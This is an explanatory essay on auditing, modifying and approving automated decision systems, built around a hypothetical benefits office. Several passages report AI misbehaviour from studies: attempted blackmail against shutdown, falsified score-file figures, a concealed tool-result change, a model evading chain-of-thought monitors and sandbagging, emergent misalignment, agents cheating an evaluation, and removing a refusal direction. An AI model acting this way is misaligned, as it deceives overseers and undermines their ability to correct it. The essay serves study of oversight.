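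Explanations after the fact are most useful where experts already know what a good reason looks like. In one of Reed and colleagues' examples, a doctor sees which parts of an X-ray led to a finding of cancer and checks whether a doctor would look at the same parts. The benefits office can't make this kind of check, because nobody can recognize an irregular claim by looking at its 15 numbers. The office might do better with a model that is simple enough to read.

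### Reading a language model's internal numbers

LIME describes a model from the outside, while interpretability researchers try to read the numbers the model computes with. One of the most detailed attempts is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which examines several Claude models made by the American company Anthropic.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, which one layer after another updates. Only the list in the last layer translates directly into a score for every possible next token. Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, translates the lists in earlier layers too. They calculated how much a slight change in each number of an earlier layer would shift the numbers in the last layer, for the same token and for later ones, and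 averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gave them one table per layer, J, which they use as follows:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of numbers in the earlier layer, W is the model's table for turning the last layer into scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares are those that the internal state makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across many contexts.

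In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they swapped the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". So the words in the lens correspond to something that affects the answer, whereas LIME's formula only describes the computation from outside.

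The readable part is small. About 25 of these word directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the internal numbers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows mostly noise. It can show only concepts that fit in a single token, and it lists them without showing how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might be parts of one thought or of three. At some points, Gurnee and colleagues could make no sense of the words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable part to the thoughts a person can describe, and the rest to the circuits that adjust posture.

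Even so, the lens can reveal information missing from the output. In a test scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model wrote that the situation was a test in only 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Most runs still ended without blackmail, so the model's good behaviour did not depend only on treating the scenario as a test. In an audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed false figures into a score file that it was supposed to improve honestly.

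A benefits office could use the lens only on a model whose internal numbers it can access. It couldn't use the lens on a supplier's model if it can only send text and get text back. The blog post *J-Space*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can use the method too.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes no mathematics, but a supplier may show users only a summary, as OpenAI does. Even the full text is useful for inspection only if it reflects the computation that leads to the answer.

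There is good reason to expect that a language model's written reasoning reflects part of how it reaches its answer. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a standard language model can perform only a fixed number of steps per token, so to work on a problem for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. They also found that removing the readable directions damaged the model's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, which suggests that it relied partly on what it wrote.

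But the text a model writes can carry part of its computation and still omit what an inspector most needs to know. In another of the audits, Opus 4.6 received a wrong result from a software tool and replaced it with the correct value without mentioning the change. The lens showed the words "hiding" and "secret" around that point.

Developers have known for some time that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over AI agents. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the degree to which someone who reads the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. The model's system card calls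 the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. It stressed that most of these results came from tests in which people had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety and security limits less often than Sol overall. The results are therefore better evidence of what Astra can conceal when told to than of how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

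The design of future models may matter more than these test results. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that send their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read the models' reasoning steps. If Gurnee and colleagues are right that a model writes down its steps because it has no other way to continue a long computation, a design that lets it continue internally removes much of the need to write. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

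### Partial reading and a complete list of rules

Those who expect interpretability to let owners inspect systems again can argue that critics demand too much. Probably nobody at DEC had all 6,200 of XCON's rules in mind, and people accept an official's reasons without examining the official's brain. An owner needs to know which considerations drove a decision, and Gurnee and colleagues have shown that some of these can be read and affect the answer. Reading them takes one matrix multiplication per layer, which is little enough computation to screen large numbers of transcripts. The lens can also be used alongside other tools, including some that describe internal states in whole sentences, though these require more computation and their descriptions can contain fabrications.

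The argument is convincing as far as finding reasons goes, but a complete list of rules also lets its owner establish that something is absent. DEC could have searched all 6,200 rules for a particular component and known that no rule mentioned it. If the word "nationality" never appears in the lens, the model may still use nationality in a part of the computation that the lens doesn't read. (Written rules can bring nationality in indirectly too, as the rule about the tax register does with newcomers, but there the owner has the whole text to examine.)

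Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. They found that routine computations can bypass the readable part, and they can't predict which tasks will do so. With the readable directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that need two or more steps of reasoning fell close to zero. Sorting applications into those to refer and those to leave alone may be more like the first two tasks. If so, the lens would reveal least about the kind of decision that the benefits office wants to inspect. Nobody has tested this on benefits applications, and the result might change if the office made the model write out its steps.

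If "pregnant" kept appearing in the lens when the model recommended referrals, the head of claims would have good reason to suspend those referrals and investigate. Even if the word never appeared, the office would have to compare how often the model refers parents who took leave with how often it refers everyone else.

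## Changing how the system behaves

Suppose the benefits office has a fourth rule that sends anyone who moved home in the past ten months to an investigator. The head of claims learns that many of these applicants had left a violent partner or lost a tenancy, and wants the office to stop using recent moves. The office can make this change in its written rules or in its forest. With the rules, it can tell beforehand whose files the change will affect, which it can't do with the forest.

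### Deleting a rule

In last year's log of 10,000 applications, the fourth rule fired in 600 cases. In 150 of them another rule fired too, so an investigator would have received the file anyway. In the other 450, the move was the only reason for the referral. Deleting the rule removes exactly those 450 referrals and reduces the total from 1,450 to 1,000. The office can print the 450 names before anyone changes the program.

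The head of claims may still be disappointed, because people who have moved remain more likely to face an investigator even though the office no longer counts a move against them. Under the other three rules, the office refers 150 of the 600 people who moved, or 25%, but only 850 of the 9,400 who didn't, or 9%.

The office can count the lost referrals exactly, because none of its rules uses another rule's result. This is rarely true of larger programs. If the fourth rule also marked a household as "unsettled", and a later rule withheld advance payments from unsettled households, deleting the fourth rule would release those payments as well. A programmer would have to search the code for the mark to find this link. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) cites the American trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently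 because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

### Removing a field from the forest

In the forest there is no rule about moving to delete. The office can remove the column "months at the present address" from its 8,000 past cases and train a new forest on the other 14 fields. It then resets the threshold so that the new forest also refers 1,000 of last year's applications. Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

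| Applicants | Number | Referred by the old forest | Referred by the new forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved in the past ten months | 600 | 240 (40%) | 190 (32%) |
| Did not move | 9,400 | 760 (8%) | 810 (9%) |

The new forest has no column for moves, but it still refers a far larger share of people who moved than of people who didn't. New tenants often pay higher rents, and people who move to another town may be out of work for a while, so rent and work history partly indicate whether someone moved. Without the column for moves, the training procedure relies more on these two fields.

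The totals also don't show how many individual referrals changed. For example, 200 people whom the old forest referred might drop out and 200 others might take their places, including 180 who had not moved. Some of these swaps are due to random sampling in the training. The office can find out how many by retraining a few times with all 15 fields and counting the files that switch between referred and not referred.

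Sculley and colleagues at Google called this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model uses the fields x₁ to xₙ and its owner removes one of them, the weights of all the others may change. They extended the principle to learning settings, sampling methods and the selection of data. Their paper draws on years of experience with Google's systems but reports no measurements, so an owner can't use it to predict how large the side effects will be. To find out, they recommend removing each field in turn, retraining and comparing the results. For the forest, that means 15 short training runs, perhaps an afternoon's work.

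The office could also keep the old forest and enter the same value, say 60 months, for every applicant. An applicant's real move would then not affect the score, and rent would not gain influence, because the forest would not be retrained. But the office would have to choose the value carefully. If some trees give a higher score to a long stay combined with a high rent, entering 60 months for everyone would raise the scores of people with high rents.

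### Five means of changing a learned model

Owners and suppliers can change how a system behaves by changing its data, for example by removing a column. They also have four other methods, some of which apply only to language models and other neural networks.

| Means | What changes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The cases, fields and verdicts from which the model learns | Whoever trains the model |
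| Training objective | The quantity that training tries to minimise or maximise | Whoever trains the model |
| Fine-tuning | The weights of a finished model, through further training on a smaller set of examples | Whoever holds the weights, and customers of suppliers that offer fine-tuning as a service |
| System prompt | The text that an operator places ahead of every conversation with a language model | Almost anyone who builds a service on the model |
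| Direct edits | Selected weights, or the internal numbers (activations) while the model is running | Whoever holds the weights |

An owner who trains its own model can also change the verdicts in the training data. If past investigators searched files more thoroughly when the person had moved, they will have found more irregularities in those files, and the forest's scores will reflect that extra scrutiny as well as the facts. The office could have a second investigator re-examine a sample and correct the archive. It would know which verdicts it had corrected, but it would not know how the scores would change until it had retrained the model.

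The training objective lets the office state more directly what it wants. Suppose it uses a training procedure that minimises this total:

errors + λ × gap

Here "errors" is the number of past cases the model gets wrong, "gap" is the difference in referral rates between people who moved and people who didn't, and λ is the weight the office gives that difference. One model makes 900 errors with a gap of 0.23, and another makes 930 errors with a gap of 0.05. If λ is 100, the totals are 923 and 935, so the procedure selects the first model. If λ is 200, they are 946 and 940, so it selects the second.

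The office can predict that a higher λ will favour a smaller gap, but not how the model will narrow the gap. The model could refer fewer people who moved or more people who didn't. A badly chosen objective can cause worse problems. For example, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained partly on users' approval, made the model flatter people until the company withdrew the update.

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

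If the office used a language model instead of a forest, it could fine-tune the model on a few hundred files in which the right recommendation did not depend on a recent move. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else, so it may change the model's behaviour on other subjects too.

In an extreme case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or harmful to the user. Some were proposals that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

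The team also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in this dataset the user asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model did not become misaligned. Anyone who checked only the code in the two datasets could not have told which one would produce a hostile model.

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect in other subjects, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, and in smaller models, with as few as half a billion weights. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. But the damage can be easy to repair. Researchers at OpenAI found in the same year that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples made such a model behave well again.

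An owner would rather know about the damage before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs by recording the model's internal numbers as it processed the test questions before the narrow training. They found that these numbers could help predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be after training. They also found that the training shifted these numbers in similar directions for the training examples and the unrelated test questions, which may explain why the effect spreads. Among strong runs, none of the training schedules they tried kept the model better aligned elsewhere while teaching it the narrow task equally well.

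These experiments show that an owner can't limit the effects of training to one subject just by using examples only from that subject. They used deliberately bad data, so they don't imply that fine-tuning on correct benefits decisions would make a model act against applicants.

### Instructions in the system prompt

An owner who can't train a model can still write instructions for it. The benefits office might add an instruction to the system prompt to ignore how recently an applicant has moved. This takes a minute, costs almost nothing and doesn't change the weights, so the office can undo it just as fast. Anyone can read the instruction, but they can't tell from it how the model will combine it with the rest of the prompt and the application.

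Elon Musk's company xAI had trouble with such instructions several times in 2025. Its chatbot Grok answers users' posts on the social network X. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The problem lasted a few hours.

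xAI had a review process for changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In February the chatbot had briefly censored certain sources, and the company had blamed an unauthorised change then as well. After the May incident it began publishing the prompts and promised extra checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures deal with who may change the prompt. They give the company no better way to foresee what an approved change will do.

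In July the company approved the change itself. It instructed Grok, among other things, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, and within days Grok was praising Hitler in public replies. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI reversed the changes. In an apology on 12 July, the company said that the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours and that it had run experiments to find out which lines were responsible. Its engineers needed these experiments even though they could read the whole prompt.

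An owner can therefore change the system prompt quickly and undo the change, but can't reliably predict its effect. A company that answers the public on a large network can also do considerable damage in 16 hours. The benefits office could first test its new sentence on pairs of applications that differ only in the date of the last move.

### Editing weights and activations

Direct edits to the model come closest to deleting a rule. An engineer works out which internal numbers carry a piece of information and changes only those, instead of training the model on examples.

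Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a well-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treat part of a layer as a lookup table, a matrix W. It receives a list of numbers k that stands for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and returns another list, Wk, that carries a fact about it, such as its location in Paris. To make the model place the tower in Rome, the engineer needs a matrix that returns a different list, v. In its simplest form, the edit is:

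W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix returns v for the Eiffel Tower, since W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. But the edit also affects every other subject whose list x resembles k. The share of the change that x receives is (k·x)/(k·k). If k = (1, 0) and x = (0.6, 0.8), a subject that the engineer didn't intend to edit receives 60% of the change. ROME uses a refined formula that changes the results for typical inputs less, but it can't avoid changing some of them.

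An edit can also fail to update facts that depend on the edited one. For example, a model that learns a country has a new prime minister should also give a new answer about the prime minister's spouse. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested this in 2023. In one of their tests, models edited with ROME got the edited fact right about nine times in ten, but got questions that depended on it right less than one time in ten. The same year, Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test of 5,000 edits and also found that editing methods did not consistently update related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

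Wanli Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single edit could make a model's performance collapse on many unrelated tasks. Akshat Gupta and colleagues traced the collapses under ROME to irregularities in its code, and no longer saw them after correcting the code. This correction prevents the worst failures, but an edit can still fail to change other facts that follow from it.

Engineers can also change the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights, as in the experiment that turned "soccer" into "rugby". Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models that controls whether the model refuses a request. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The effect is strong and easy to repeat, but it concerns refusal in general. Nobody has shown a comparable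 direction for "has moved home recently", so the office would first have to find one.

### Evidence that targeted changes work

The best evidence that developers can correct a chosen fault in a language model comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures, including deception, invented claims, social bias and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and paired each with a small open model of two to seven billion weights. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct the failures.

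Five agents worked on a failure at the same time. Each agent surveyed earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

For each test, the score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the training has closed:

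closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap to 1.00. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests per failure with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero overall.

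The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The top-ranked method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all comparisons in Petri, a tool that stages longer conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak through fine-tuning.

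"Mitigated" can mean very different degrees of improvement. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while ideas from human researchers, who had no chance to test and improve them, closed 20%. For sycophancy, the complete set-up closed only 23% and 29% in the runs that Chen and colleagues used to compare parts of their system. The figures for the best methods are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

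These results are compatible with Betley's. His team trained on harmful examples and then looked for damage elsewhere, while the agents searched for helpful training and discarded whatever failed the checks. The choice of checks mattered, because when the agents optimised a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one failure can worsen another, and that their checks may miss harm to abilities they didn't measure.

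For this reason, in a further experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had the agent handle all ten failures together and rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of them. An agent built on the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

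This is encouraging for an owner that has the weights and good tests for the fault it wants to correct. But the agents succeeded by trying many changes and measuring each one, without knowing which would work, whereas the office knew the 450 names in advance. The agents also had to be watched. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance.

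### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla has had to change the same behaviour in written code and in a learned system. Drivers often roll slowly past stop signs instead of halting, and in October 2020 the company released a function that let its cars do the same. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the American road safety regulator NHTSA, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be travelling at less than 5.6 miles per hour towards a junction where every road has a stop sign. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility had to be sufficient, and no road at the junction could have a speed limit above 30 miles per hour. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

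Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function in all 53,822 cars that might have it. It planned to start releasing the new software in early February. The company could identify the behaviour, the conditions under which it occurred and the software version that would end it, much as the office could list its 450 referrals.

Removing the function did not guarantee that every car would stop. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, and the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included not coming to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023). One possible reason is that even a written instruction to stop works only if the car recognises the sign, and Tesla already used learned networks for that.

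Tesla then replaced most of the written driving instructions with a network trained on videos of human driving. It made the switch for city streets in 2024 and completed it that September (Fortune, 2025). Musk had demonstrated an early version in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes how the car slowed at a stop sign, rolled over the painted line and drove on. Musk said no line of code instructed it to stop. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of people stop completely at stop signs.

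If that figure is right, 10,000 clips of drivers at stop signs contain 50 full stops and 9,950 rolling ones. A network that imitates those drivers will learn to roll. To show it equal numbers of both, Tesla would have to use each clip of a full stop 199 times, discard nearly all the clips of rolling stops, or stage new full stops. Musk said that regulators had insisted on full stops and that Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to make them. Tesla could also add a written rule outside the network that forces the car to halt, but the rule would not change what the network has learned.

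The evidence for this second change is much weaker than for the first. An official filing documents the 2022 recall with dates, conditions and version numbers, whereas the account of the retraining relies on Musk's remarks during a pixelated livestream. The car failed to stop during the same drive, which suggests that any training it had already received was not enough. The evidence does not include a count of how often the network stopped fully before and after the retraining.

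Later documents don't show whether the retraining ended the rolling stops. *Article 39*, Tesla's case for approval in Europe, describes the network as imitating safe human driving and calls it incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation. It reports that the system passed 99.2% of its tests at intersections in European cities, but not how often the car came to a complete stop. NHTSA's *Information Request PE25012-01* (2025), which asked Tesla about traffic violations, listed red lights, wrong-way driving and misuse of lanes, but not rolling stops. The retraining may have worked, or drivers may not bother to complain about something that almost all of them do.

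A regulator can determine whether a change to a system worked by counting what happens afterward. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, updated its software in November 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The regulator, NHTSA, has since begun investigating whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

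## Approving a system for use

The head of claims must authorise each of the benefits office's two systems before it can run on real applications. The head of claims may be approving a text of rules, a trained model with its test results, or a plan for changes that nobody has made yet. The information available at signing differs in each case.

The three written rules fit on half a page. The head of claims can compare each one with the benefits statute and work out the outcome for any application, including future ones. The head can't tell from the text whether the programmer's code follows it or how many parents the third rule will apply to, so the office has to test for both. It must also check that the approved text is still in use, because a supplier can change a system. For example, Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, gave scripted answers until its supplier added generative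 ones.

Nobody can approve the forest by reading its 100,000 questions, so the head of claims has to rely on a test report. Suppose the office kept 2,000 of its 8,000 past cases out of the training, and the forest picked 300 of them, of which 180 were irregular. This result gives some idea of how the forest will do on a large batch of similar files, though its reliability depends on the statistics. The head of claims can't use it to determine what the forest will do with the next application, or whether a lawyer would accept the forest's reasons.

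Approving a plan for future changes means authorising models that don't exist yet, so the head of claims can read only the procedure: what the office may change, which tests a new version must pass, and what happens if it fails.

### Finland's law on automated decisions

Since 1 May 2023, Finnish law has governed the approval of written rules for systems that make a public authority's final decisions without a person checking and approving each one. The conditions are in two acts. Under the first, *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlex, 2023), an authority may automate a matter only if nothing in it calls for case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already judged the parts that do. The person concerned must be able to ask the authority for a free review, decided by a human, unless the decision fully grants what that person applied for.

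In its bill, the Finnish Government said that an authority looking for matters suitable for automation should identify cases that recur with the same essential features and that it would always decide in the same way, for example because income above a fixed amount always meets a certain condition. Matters that need some judgement can be partly automated. A tax official can weigh a taxpayer's reasons for claiming a deduction, enter the result and leave the rest to the system.

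The authority then writes processing rules, which the law defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to guide automated data processing. According to the bill, an expert describes in ordinary language, perhaps with flow charts, how the conditions in the legislation become steps in the processing. The rules are not program code, and their form must allow someone to judge whether they are lawful.

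The second act, in the text of the Finnish Parliament's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp* (2023), sets out what the authority has to do with these rules:

1. **Document them.** The documents must show that the rules are lawful, including how the authority avoids discrimination, establishes the facts and gives reasons. Someone has to check their legality and approve them, and the authority records that person's name and the date.
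2. **Check the system against them.** The authority does this before first use and again whenever it changes the procedure.
3. **Make a deployment decision and publish it.** The decision states the legal grounds, the documents behind it, the planned starting date and who made it. The authority must make a new one if a change means that it has to reassess the conditions for deployment.
4. **Monitor the results.** A named person is responsible for quality control and for handling errors, which the authority must correct without delay and document.

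For at least five years after a decision, the authority must be able to show which rules decided the case and where a person took part. The steps also let a lawyer judge the text without reading code, and a tester compare the code with the text without interpreting the statute.

The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) is a deployment decision. In it the centre, a state body that supports Finland's employment services, approved automating the statements that jobseekers receive at the start and end of a job search. The decision goes through the legal conditions one by one and names the head of unit who presented the matter and the director who approved it. It lists the processing rules among its supporting documents but doesn't reproduce them. A jobseeker can therefore learn from it who approved the system and on what legal grounds, but not exactly which rule will apply.

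### Whether the law excludes learned models

Finnish agencies say they don't use learned models to make automated decisions. The KEHA Centre writes that it "only uses rules-based logic". Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says data processing with learning AI "is not used in making automated decisions", and PRH, the patent and registration office, says its automated decisions always rest on rules from legislation or established practice. These statements describe what the agencies do, and the law may allow more. The KEHA Centre's explanation closely follows the wording of the bill, so it is hardly independent evidence of what the law means.

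The new provisions do not mention artificial intelligence or learning, but they exclude learned models because they require a person to have drawn up the rules in advance. The government intended this. Its bill says that the requirement excludes techniques that rely on probabilities instead of rules, such as learning AI. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, also described the bill as limited to rule-based automation. The Finnish Ministry of Justice's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025) is slightly more cautious, saying that in practice people have taken the law to mean that a more or less autonomous AI system may not decide a case.

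A transparent learned model is a harder case. An official could copy the 15 fitted weights of a points score onto a sheet of paper, sign it and call it a rule. But the bill also lets an authority use only rules for which it can give an acceptable legal basis, and the authority would struggle to find one for adding two points because someone moved home recently. If this reading is right, a rule must be readable and its content must also come from the law, not from a pattern in past cases.

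The law excludes software that helps an official prepare a decision, but only if the official really examines the result. According to the bill, merely formal approval doesn't count as examining it. PRH, for instance, has a system that drafts decisions for its officers to check and finalise.

Suppose the benefits office were in Finland. If officials decided all 10,000 applications themselves and the forest only suggested which to examine closely, this law would not apply, though data protection law might. If the office instead paid 9,000 applicants automatically and sent officials the 1,000 applications the forest picked, it would probably break the law. This is because, according to the bill, the rules that move a case from the automated process to a person are also processing rules, so a person must have written them.

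The exclusion may not last, because the government has promised in its programme to make automated official decisions with AI possible. In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice began a study of the legal conditions, which runs until the end of 2027. An earlier project had found that authorities had few concrete plans so far to use AI in decisions.

### Robodebt

Finland's procedure relies on the person who checks a rule to stop it if it is unlawful. In Australia, government lawyers identified the legal problem in a simple rule before the government introduced it, but the government still used the rule for more than four years.

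From 2015 the Australian government searched for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, spread the total evenly over the fortnights. If the person did not produce payslips or other evidence to correct the average, the government claimed a debt.

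Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no income and receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight for the next 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 100. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, the student's income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. A calculation using that average would put the correct benefit at 500 − 0.5 × 900 = 50 dollars a fortnight and the debt at 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars, but the student owes nothing because they had no income while receiving the benefit.

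The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced the warnings to the planning stage. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not appear consistent with the legislation. Early in 2015, the Department of Human Services, which later ran the scheme, told the social services minister that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said no new legislation was necessary.

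Many people could have stopped the scheme. The Commission found that the minister, Scott Morrison, allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejected the finding. Senior officials in both departments could have insisted on a clear legal answer. From 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services did not have it finalised.

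The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised against this and shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021 a judge of that court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of it.

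The Australian lawyers could find the fault in the debt scheme from a description of its rule, before anyone received a debt notice. They could not have found it this way in a random forest. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action in time, and to answer for it if they fail to. The lawyers could detect the problem and raise it, but they had no power to stop the scheme.

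Under the Finnish procedure, someone would have had to approve the legality of Robodebt's income averaging under their own name, and the authority would have had to publish the legal grounds. Finland also extends the criminal liability of civil servants to other public employees who carry out these duties. These rules might have stopped Robodebt, because signing a false statement would have been riskier. But the Australian cabinet also had a written statement about the law, and that statement was wrong.

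### Approving changes in advance

Written rules stay the same until someone edits them, but an owner may want to retrain a learned model every few months. If each version needs a new approval, the owner has to wait for it or keep using an outdated model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application.

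The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, which became final in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- **A description of the modifications**: each planned change, in enough detail that someone can later verify it.
- **A modification protocol**: how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand and deliver the update to users.
- **An impact assessment**: the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and how the protocol limits the risks.

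The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer needs a new application for a change outside the plan if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and generally for a change to the plan itself. One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software to give fewer false alarms. If the manufacturer then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it must apply again before offering this function.

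The benefits office could write a similar plan to retrain the forest every January on the same 15 fields and reset the threshold so that about 1,000 files go to investigators. It would test each new version on recent files kept out of the training, and release it only if at least as many referrals proved irregular as before and the gap between people who had moved and people who hadn't did not grow. Adding a field, or using the score to delay payments, would need a new approval.

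A plan like this can let accuracy decline gradually. Suppose the office relaxes the first test to accept a new version if its share of correct referrals is at least 98% of its predecessor's. If 60% of referrals are correct at the start, ten successive versions could reduce the share to 0.60 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 49% without any of them failing the test. The office can prevent this by also comparing each version with the one that the head of claims originally approved.

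### Approving an argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use, with evidence for each step. A test report doesn't explain why its results are good enough for that use. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have long written safety cases. The benefits office might argue that its forest will not seriously harm honest applicants because payments continue during an investigation, investigators clear honest files within two weeks, and the head of claims can switch the forest off the same day. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a critic can check and challenge each one separately without being able to read the forest.

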